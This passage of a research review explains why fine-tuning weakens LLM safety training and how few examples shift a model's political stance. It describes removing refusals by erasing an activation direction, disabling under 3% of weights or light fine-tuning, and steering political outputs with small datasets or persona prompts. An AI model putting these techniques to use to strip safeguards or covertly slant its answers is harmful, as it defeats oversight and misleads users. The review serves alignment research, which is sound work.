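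However, shallowness can't be the whole problem, because fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke safety training that reached much deeper into the answer. To deepen it, the researchers trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. With the first ten tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the original model went on to produce harmful content 51.5% of the time and the retrained one 2.9%. The retrained model also lost less safety from harmless fine-tuning.

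How shallow safety training is also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training material in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.

### One direction and a few per cent of the weights

A language model represents each token of a request as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers mark a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in its activation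 space that largely controls refusal.

A point's projection onto a direction is the length of the shadow it casts on a line in that direction. For the point (2, 1) and the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, we find the projection by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting two arrow-lengths, (1.2, 1.6), from the point leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the arrow. This removes the part of the point that lies along the arrow and keeps everything else. Removing one direction discards half of the possible variation in two dimensions, but only one part in 4,096 when there are 4,096 dimensions.

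When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed accuracy on general knowledge, science and school mathematics in most models, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, some of whose questions are close to topics that models refuse.

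In some models, the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) affects how well erasing the refusal direction works. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of a different set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. The researchers don't know what the direction represents. It could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than for refusing.

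Later work found more structure in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each. Pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, though, which suggests a shared core. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

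Safety behaviour also appears to be concentrated in a small share of the weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing but not for general tasks. Disabling these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Accuracy fell to about 35% when they disabled the weights most important for safety without sparing those that also served general tasks.

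Fine-tuning does not seem to remove refusals simply by overwriting these few weights, because refusals can disappear even when the weights are frozen. Wei and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2 7B on harmless examples from Alpaca. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen, 94% with the most safety-relevant 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing made a clear difference only with ten examples, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the absolute rates may be too high, but the lack of protection is clear. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism.

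Refusal depends on a small part of the model. This explains why someone can deliberately remove it without damaging much else, but not why harmless training can remove it by accident. If anything, it makes this more puzzling, because training for another purpose should usually leave such a small part unchanged.

### Curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* with the puzzle of why training on school mathematics often weakens a model's refusals, when a simple geometric argument suggests it shouldn't. If a model's n weights are treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and safety depends on only d of those dimensions, a random step puts on average d/n of its squared length into the safety-relevant ones. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 safety-relevant dimensions, that is one eight-millionth.

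Their explanation is that training doesn't follow a straight line. The gradient gives the steepest way down from the current point only, and as the model moves, that direction turns. A path that starts at a right angle to the sensitive directions can bend into them. The paper proves that this happens under what it calls the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in the weights and hardly at all on the rest.
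- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning update has almost no component along those directions.
- Curvature coupling: the way the gradient turns as the model moves has a substantial component along them.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers use the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how much a small change in the weights changes the model's output probabilities. For a small change Δ, the loss of safety is approximately

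½ Δᵀ F Δ

This is the KL divergence between the original and the altered model on prompts where safety matters. The change in the weights after training for a short time t is approximately

Δ(t) = −t g + ½ t² H g

Here g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The first term is harmless because of initial orthogonality, but the second is not, because of curvature coupling.

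A model with only two weights shows the effect. Let x be a weight that matters for the new task and y one that matters for safety, both starting at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.2xy. At the start, a small change in y doesn't affect this loss, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, increasing y reduces the loss too, and training begins to push y. For small t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t². If the sensitivity to y is 100, the safety loss is ½ × 100 × y²:

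| Training time | x (new task) | y (safety) | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 8 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, because y grows with the square of time and the loss with the square of y. Someone who checked the model at time 0.5 would see almost no damage and might conclude that the training was safe. In general, safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the sensitivity along the safety-relevant directions, γ is the strength of the coupling and t is the training time. Openly harmful data would probably give the first update a sizeable component along y. The damage would then start immediately, but y would grow in proportion to time and the safety loss only with the square of time.

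The theorem requires strong assumptions. The original model must already behave ideally on the safety task, although the researchers say a weaker condition would be enough. The loss must be smooth, and training must proceed in infinitely small steps. The law also covers only the beginning of training, and the researchers don't say how many real training steps that is. Even within that period, the law doesn't hold at the very start if the first update has even a slight component along the safety directions, because that component dominates until the curvature term overtakes it.

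The experiments test parts of this theory but not the fourth-power law itself. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They then calculated how far each dataset had moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated the datasets that made the models harmful from those that didn't. It did not separate them with LoRA, which the researchers attribute partly to the new directions LoRA introduces.

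They describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold, but the conditions may not always hold in practice. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 maths problems. Full fine-tuning on the summaries raised it to 1.77, and full fine-tuning on the maths problems raised it to 1.38.

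### Routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of harm largely intact but disrupts "routing", the paper's term for the last stage of processing, which turns that representation into a refusal.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They used the released models and two further versions of each, to which they had given extra safety training with 256 or about 10,000 examples. The results for the released models on Alpaca, with scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU as a measure of general ability, were:

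| Model and method | Attack success rate: before → 100 examples → 5,000 | MMLU: before → 100 examples → 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6% → 55.0% → 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6% → 68.2% → 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3% → 69.7% → 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3% → 74.2% → 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, but LoRA training on 100 examples did not. Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities. Llama's MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The loss of refusals therefore shows what harsh training can do, and should not be expected from every 100-example run.

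Guo and colleagues tested whether safety is unusually fragile by comparing it with other skills they had recently taught the models. After training on the same 100 examples, Llama's accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions, fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's fell from 96.1% to 91.4%. Scores for recalling news articles fell by 6.4 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. These losses are much smaller than the loss of refusals. The comparison is not exact, because a refusal can flip when one opening word becomes slightly more probable than another, whereas the correct science answer may start out much more probable than the alternatives.

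Earlier researchers had attributed the weakening of safety training to particular harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After fine-tuning on these, attacks on Llama still succeeded 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Gradient conflict makes the damage worse in most cases but isn't necessary for it.

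To examine routing more closely, they read the model's intermediate states as if each were the final one and checked which next words it favoured. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up stronger. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a related pattern in models that were partway through a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal state at that point differed between harmful and harmless text, and the difference became clearer as the answer grew longer.

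Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliance words. Such a high figure was to be expected, because the model computes its next word almost directly from that state.

Recovery is better evidence, because refusals would probably not return so easily if the model had to relearn what counts as harmful. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, fifty were enough. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, without any further training, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model that had received more extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one that had received less. But some of the recovery with the refusal phrase may come from ordinary knowledge of how refusals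 continue, since such a phrase also made purely pretrained models safer in the 2024 experiments.

The curvature measurements are harder to interpret. Extra safety training reduced sensitivity along the most sensitive direction about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer, compared with 1.2 for the science skill. Guo and colleagues treat this rise as part of the cause of the lost refusals, but it could also be a by-product. They calculated sensitivity from the squared gradient on refusal answers, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its refusals. For a single token with probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so a fall in certainty from 99% to 50% raises the square of 1 − p from 0.0001 to 0.25. A model that has begun to lose its refusals will therefore appear more sensitive, whatever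 the cause.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a trained model to a pair of springs. One stands for the huge pretraining dataset and is stiff, and the other stands for the small safety dataset and is soft. If someone pulls on the two springs joined end to end, the soft one stretches much more. They call this property elasticity, and their theorem says that when further training disturbs the model,

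size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset

is about the same for both. If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the safety set, the model's fit to the safety data gets worse a thousand times as fast.

The proof treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. It also assumes that the model learns from all its data together and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. The assumption that the model learns from all its data together differs considerably from practice, because developers train models in stages and the latest stage can have far more influence than its size suggests.

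Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state should be easier than moving it away. They saved copies of three Llama models at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training backwards always produced a lower loss, but sometimes only slightly. For one pair of Llama-2 13B copies trained on safety data, the loss was 0.242 going backwards and 0.244 going forwards. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

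The other consequence is rebound, meaning that the more a model has been trained in one direction, the faster it should move back when training reverses. Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower than that of models with less safe training. The fall then slowed, which fits the idea that the models were approaching their pretrained state. The fall was also steeper in larger models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

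However, a model can learn unsafe behaviour directly from unsafe examples, even if it has no tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour. A cleaner test would train the model on data unrelated to safety and check whether it returned to how it behaved before safety training.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each altered copy on 80 harmful requests. The copies were as safe as the original models as long as their weights stayed within a certain distance of the original weights. The researchers call this region the safety basin. Outside it, safety disappeared almost at once, whereas general ability declined gradually from the start.

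A wide basin means that safety can survive considerable random changes to the weights, but fine-tuning can still remove it. A random change is spread over billions of weights, and hardly any of it falls in the few directions that matter for safety, so the basin's flat floor is what one would expect from the random-step calculation by Springer and colleagues. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a specific direction, so it can leave the basin with a much smaller change.

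Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples for five passes. Each pass moved the model further from its starting point, and it ended outside the basin with an attack success rate of 95.4%. When they mixed in 100 safe examples, the model stayed inside the basin and the rate was 0.2%. These results show where the model moved but don't explain why. They also propose the basin's average depth as a measure of how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna on this measure and had a slightly lower attack success rate after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples (85.2% against 89.2%), but two models are too few to show that the measure works.

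### Which explanations fit together

The findings about opening words, the refusal direction and routing probably describe the same process. The refusal direction appears in the activations just before the model starts to answer, and late layers turn those activations into the first word, which largely determines the rest of the answer. If fine-tuning changes that last step, a model can keep its representation of harm and still comply with harmful requests. This also explains why protecting the first five tokens works so much better than freezing safety-relevant weights. When those weights are frozen, fine-tuning can change others to produce the same compliant opening. But to make the model comply, it has to change how answers begin, or at least how they continue after a refusal has started.

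The freezing experiment is also a problem for the curvature theory. If safety were lost only by moving along a fixed set of sensitive directions, blocking much of that movement should have helped. Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but they treat this as a small correction. Their theory also requires the original model to be highly sensitive, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered sensitivity. Both groups found sensitivity concentrated in a few directions, but they disagree about how sensitive the model is along them.

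Elasticity and routing imply different things about how easily a model's refusals can be restored. If pretraining constantly pulls a model back, as elasticity suggests, restoring refusals should take more effort than removing them. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten examples repaired the damage from a hundred. The comparison is uneven, because the ten taught refusal directly and the hundred were about other things, but the result shows no sign of a strong pull.

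Evidence is mixed on whether extra safety training makes safety fall more steeply under later fine-tuning, as elasticity implies. In the full fine-tuning runs with 100 harmless examples, models given 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than models given none, in both model families and on both datasets. But models given about 10,000 ended up safer than those given 256 in every case. For Llama on Alpaca, the attack success rate was 75.4% with no extra safety examples, 85.7% with 256 and 59.6% with about 10,000.

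### Values other than refusal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals, which are unusual because a few stock phrases at the start decide the outcome. An essay on immigration has no such phrase, and its slant can depend on every paragraph, so the shallow-training explanation probably doesn't apply to essays in any simple way. It may apply to questionnaires, where the whole answer is "agree" or "disagree". If so, fine-tuning could shift a model's questionnaire score more easily than the views it expresses at length.

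Researchers have used directions in a model's activations to change its political answers as well as its refusals. The curvature theorem applies in principle to any behaviour whose ideal answers can be defined, but the accompanying experiments measured only harmfulness. The routing study compared safety with knowledge of science and news, not with values.

Elasticity has the most direct evidence outside safety. Ji and colleagues found the same rebound when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. If the idea holds for culture and politics, values that are common in the pretraining text should be easy to restore and hard to remove. A model adapted to a culture with little text online would also lose that adaptation quickly under further training. This is still a conjecture, because sentiment in film reviews is very different from cultural or political values.

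## How many examples it takes to shift a model's political stance

Fine-tuning on a hundred one-sided answers moved a 7-billion-parameter model far to the left, but moved it to the right less reliably. Fine-tuning on a few dozen changed how two other models responded to political statements. Removing refusals takes a similar number of examples, but the political results are harder to interpret because a model's score can also change when it stops declining to answer or when the test questions are worded differently. Researchers have tried the smallest datasets only on models that are now more than two years old.

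### From thousands of examples to sixteen

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) set out to build a model with the opposite political leaning to ChatGPT, which had scored as left-leaning on 14 of 15 political questionnaires. The training data began as 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers to political questions. Rozado then used another model to rephrase the questions, which brought the total to 5,282 examples. The fine-tuned model, RightWingGPT, consistently scored right of centre on questionnaires that were not in its training data. The computing, including trials and testing, cost less than $300.

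Rozado made RightWingGPT by fine-tuning Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, through OpenAI's servers, so it was not an open-weight model. The published comparison is with ChatGPT rather than with Davinci before fine-tuning, so it shows RightWingGPT's final political stance but not how much the fine-tuning changed it.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned the open-weight models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on a single graphics processor. They collected right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning ones from Reddit. They then used Llama 3 70B to discard unsuitable posts and write an instruction that each remaining post could answer, which gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for SFT. Training on posts without instructions worked poorly. For DPO they used 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples, each with a preferred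 answer and a rejected one from the opposing side.

Both methods moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis. Agiza and colleagues plotted the shifts but didn't state their size. The DPO models wrote in full, organised sentences, while the SFT models picked up the clipped style of social media.

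Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, give the most detailed measurements. They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic and one side at a time, and GPT-4 then labelled the models' free-text answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. When the test covered the same topic as the training, Llama-2 scored:

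| Topic | Before | After about 1,000 left-leaning examples | After about 1,000 right-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.98 | 0.86 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.96 | 0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.99 | 0.88 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.99 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.34 |

The right-hand column varies so much because the share of training answers that leaned right varied by topic. By GPT-4's own labels, only 43% of the supposedly right-leaning answers about gender leaned right, and only 35% of those about science. After training, 43% of Llama-2's answers about gender and 36% of those about science leaned right, so the model reproduced the mix in its data. The test questions seem to include the training questions, so some of these scores may reflect memorised answers.

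Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 on smaller datasets of questions about gender and sexuality and tested it on other topics, so memorisation can't explain the results. A hundred left-leaning examples moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1 and its immigration score from about zero to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples moved the economy and race scores well to the right but hardly changed the immigration score. At the rates estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, training on a hundred answers of this length costs less than a cent.

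Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 political examples into Alpaca's 52,000 everyday ones, so about 2% of the data was political. Llama-2 still shifted substantially. This shows that political examples can shift a model even when diluted, but it doesn't show that fewer would be enough, because the model was still trained on all 1,000.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) used the fewest examples. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on 16 left-leaning or 33 right-leaning examples, and the paper describes its datasets in general as two to three dozen. The examples were based on the 12 items of a psychological scale of social and economic conservatism, with answers of one or two sentences. Llama's training was not especially light, with 20 passes through the examples and a LoRA setup that also trained some layers in full, so that 27% of the weights could change.

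| Study | Model | Examples | Method | Test | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Davinci (closed) | 5,282 | Fine-tuning through OpenAI | Questionnaires | Ended right of centre; no score before training |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 9,000 right or 11,000 left | SFT with LoRA | Political Compass, GPT-4 ratings | Intended direction; size not stated |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 2,800 right or 2,300 left | DPO with LoRA | Political Compass, GPT-4 ratings | Intended direction; size not stated |
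| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (closed) | About 1,000 right, on the economy | SFT | Free text on the economy | −0.78 → 0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | About 1,000 right, on the economy | SFT | Free text on the economy | −0.66 → 0.88 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 100 left, on gender | SFT | Free text on immigration | −0.02 → about −0.7 |
| Wachter and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (closed) | Two to three dozen | SFT | Free text on 105 statements | Declined 92.6% → 0.4% (left), 1.7% (right) |
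| Wachter and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 left or 33 right | SFT with LoRA | Free text on 105 statements | Declined 55.0% → 3.5% (left), 12.6% (right) |

### Declining to answer and changing an answer

Fine-tuning most obviously changed how often the models declined to take a side, which the last two rows of the table show. Wachter and colleagues put each statement to each model 105 times and let it respond freely. Another language model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or marked them as declining. GPT-3.5 took a side only 7% of the time before fine-tuning and almost always did afterwards.

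To separate this change from a change of opinion, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the position of each respondent and the difficulty of each question together. The first stage considers only whether a model declines:

P(declines) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the value of θ at which a model declines to answer a particular statement half the time, and α is how sharply that statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, a model with θ = 2 declines 88% of the time, and one with θ = −2 declines 12%. The second stage leaves out refusals and applies similar logic to each step from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", producing a separate score for how far the model leans left or right.

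Suppose a model declines to respond to 90 out of 100 statements, gives left-leaning answers to 7 and right-leaning answers to 3. After training, it answers all 100, with 70 left-leaning answers and 30 right-leaning ones. It now gives ten times as many left-leaning answers, but they still make up 70% of the answers it gives. The first stage would show a large change and the second stage would show none.

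In the actual experiment, both scores changed, and the fine-tuned models moved to the left and right of the originals. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less partisan than earlier studies suggested. However, the fine-tuned models set the ends of the scale, so a model between them isn't necessarily in the political centre. GPT-3.5's original score depends on the few responses in which it took a side, and these may not be typical of how it would respond to the other statements. The study, which Wachter and colleagues call a pilot, covered only six models, and its training examples and many of its test statements drew on the same psychological scale.

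A model that declines to give a political opinion may still have a lean. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, found that many models said they had no opinion when asked directly, but leaned left when they had to choose an option on the Political Compass. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and argues that post-training makes the model's answers neutral but leaves its partisan structure intact. If so, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples might mainly expose an existing lean. But that can't be the whole explanation, because similar training also produced right-leaning models.

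### What political tests measure

The forced choices may create part of the model's apparent lean, though Korver and colleagues think they reveal its underlying beliefs. Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models give substantively different answers when they must pick one of the Political Compass's four options than when they can write freely.

Asking for free-text answers doesn't remove the problem if the prompt demands a position. Chen and colleagues told the models to answer with a distinct political stance, whether left, right or neutral. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2's answers on immigration were 50% left-leaning, 48% right-leaning and 2% neutral. Its score was therefore almost zero because left- and right-leaning answers cancelled out, not because the answers were balanced. The experiment shows which side a model takes when told to take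 one, and its answers to ordinary questions may differ.

Chen and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass statements and had Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers. All 24 models still moved in the intended direction, but the size of the shift changed a good deal. Right-leaning training on race had moved Llama-2 by 1.34 on questions about race, but by only 0.03 on the Political Compass. Across all six topics, right-leaning training moved Llama-2 by at most 0.34 and GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, while left-leaning training moved Llama-2 by 0.52 to 0.71. The direction of these shifts is therefore better established than their size, especially for Llama-2 trained on right-leaning data.

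A model's measured stance also depends on what the questions are about. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss questionnaire about political principles but centre-right on Swiss referendum bills. A likely explanation is that models reject more proposals when the trade-offs are explicit. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals appears further right. Fine-tuning that only made a model more likely to disagree could therefore also make it appear to have moved right.

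Small shifts in a model's Political Compass score can be noise. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), random answers give a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis (standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points). A model that answered at random would score more than two points from its economic average in about three tests out of ten.

Rewording the prompt can also shift a model's political position. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Rephrasing the prompt moved Mistral 7B's average position by about 1.6 points and the other models' by 0.3 to 0.9. Larger models were generally more stable when the answer options were reordered, but not when the prompt was rephrased. The prompt's language also matters. *Multilingual Political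 Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 14 languages and found that English drew the most left-libertarian answers.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's measured political stance more than training does. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned several models on eight datasets and ran about 3,000 tests. Prompt wording had a strong effect, but whether the training data was political made no significant difference. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings, because political text isn't necessarily one-sided. It suggests that a consistent slant in the examples matters more than their subject.

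### Two words in the prompt

Prompting is an alternative to fine-tuning that needs no training data. Bernardelle and colleagues had seven models take the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people, then repeated the test with a political label added to each person's description. The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction. Llama 3.1 8B moved 4.5 points to the right on the economic axis and 3.7 points towards authoritarian on the social axis. The 70-billion-parameter version moved 4.7 and 7.2 points on the same axes.

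The label "left-libertarian" worked less well. It moved Llama 3.1 8B by less than a point on either axis, and three of the four smallest models moved right on economics. Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right, perhaps because "libertarian" also suggests free markets. All the models with 70 billion parameters or more moved left as intended.

Longer personas could change a model's answers simply by adding text to the prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) compared persona descriptions of 70 to 250 words with a neutral prompt of matching length and showed that length did not cause the change in answers.

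Korver and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. They used the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models from *PoliTune*, and gave the original versions and five other models a one-sentence instruction to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. Both approaches worked, but the prompted models tended to stay further left than the fine-tuned ones, whichever side they were supposed to take. They attribute this to the original models' political lean, which fine-tuning partly overwrites but a prompt leaves in place.

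### Bias, persuasion and reasoning

The audit also tested whether taking a side changes how a model describes liberals and conservatives. Korver and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 profiles of ordinary Americans, asked each model to complete a sentence about each person, and then swapped the word "liberal" for "conservative". The bias score is the difference in how favourably the model described the two versions, on a scale from −10 (favouring liberals) to 10.

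| Model | Left-wing version | Original | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, role-playing | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | −1.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, role-playing | −3.25 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

Fine-tuning produced less of this bias than role-playing did, even though it shifted the models' politics further. This is probably because a model told to act as a partisan exaggerates the role, including contempt for the other side. Left-wing role-playing also made Llama 3 more toxic about conservative politicians than about liberal ones, with a gap of 4.0 points on a 10-point scale. After fine-tuning, the gap was 2.4 points.

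To test persuasiveness, the study asked 192 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to rate their agreement with statements on abortion, healthcare and a carbon tax before and after reading a model's argument. Models that wrote with more anger and toxicity in the other tests tended to change readers' opinions more (correlation 0.64). This doesn't show that anger caused the change, because the models differed in many other ways. The study also didn't include arguments from politically unaligned models, so it can't show whether giving a model a political side makes it more persuasive.

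Fine-tuning weakened some models' reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 51.2% after left-leaning training but was almost unchanged, at 60.9%, after right-leaning training. Mistral 7B fell from 50.6% to 45.0% after left-leaning training and to 26.6%, barely better than guessing, after right-leaning training. The right-leaning Mistral also had the largest drop in truthfulness. Korver and colleagues suspect the quality of the social media data, which nobody had checked for accuracy. All their fine-tuned models came from that one project, so the drops may be due more to its data than to political fine-tuning in general.

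### Newer models

The audit appeared in 2026, but the models fine-tuned for it date from 2023 and 2024. More recent models can be shifted with larger datasets. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 52,304 articles from Wikipedia or on the matching articles from Grokipedia. They measured how often the model accepted the arguments of left-leaning and right-leaning users in five-turn debates. Changing the training text moved the gap in acceptance from 13.1 percentage points in favour of left-leaning users to 1.2 points in favour of right-leaning ones. The debates are a more realistic test than a questionnaire, but the dataset is hundreds of times larger than the smallest ones that worked on Llama-2.

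*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports political shifts in Gemma 3 12B after LoRA training on narrow datasets, some of them not openly political. The experiments with 16 to 100 openly partisan examples do not appear to have been replicated on an open-weight model released in 2025 or 2026. That little data can still remove refusals from newer models, so a similar amount would probably have some effect on their politics. However, developers now do much more training after pretraining, and nobody seems to have measured whether this makes a model's political stance harder to shift.

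## How narrow training data changes opinions it never mentions

Fine-tuning a model on 200 answers about economics can change what it writes about criminal justice, medicine and the environment. This shift in opinions on topics absent from the training data is called ideological generalisation. Chen and colleagues had already found that the effects of openly political training spread from one topic to another. Newer experiments produced similar shifts with data a company might use for ordinary purposes, so a developer could change a model's politics without meaning to. The shifts were large in a closed OpenAI model and much smaller in an open-weight model trained on the same data.

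### Fifty to two hundred ordinary answers

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed model, on small sets of questions and answers written with the help of a language model. For economics, they used 200 questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, and the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated capital income is. The researchers checked by hand and with keyword searches that the answers stayed on topic.

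| Subject | Examples | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 200 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Business and finance advice | 62 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
| Musical taste | 100 | Country-loving conservative, hip-hop-loving progressive |
| Music aesthetics | 150 | Classical snob, open to everything |
| Food safety | 100 | Scientific, accurate in a wellness-magazine tone, false |
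| Workplace policy | 50 | Advice that stresses systemic causes and inclusion |
| Food supplements | 50 | Marketing copy with accurate but selective claims |

Apart from the false food-safety set, the answers are factually defensible, and none contains slurs or conspiracy theories.

To measure the effect, GPT-4.1 acted as a judge and scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each test prompt:

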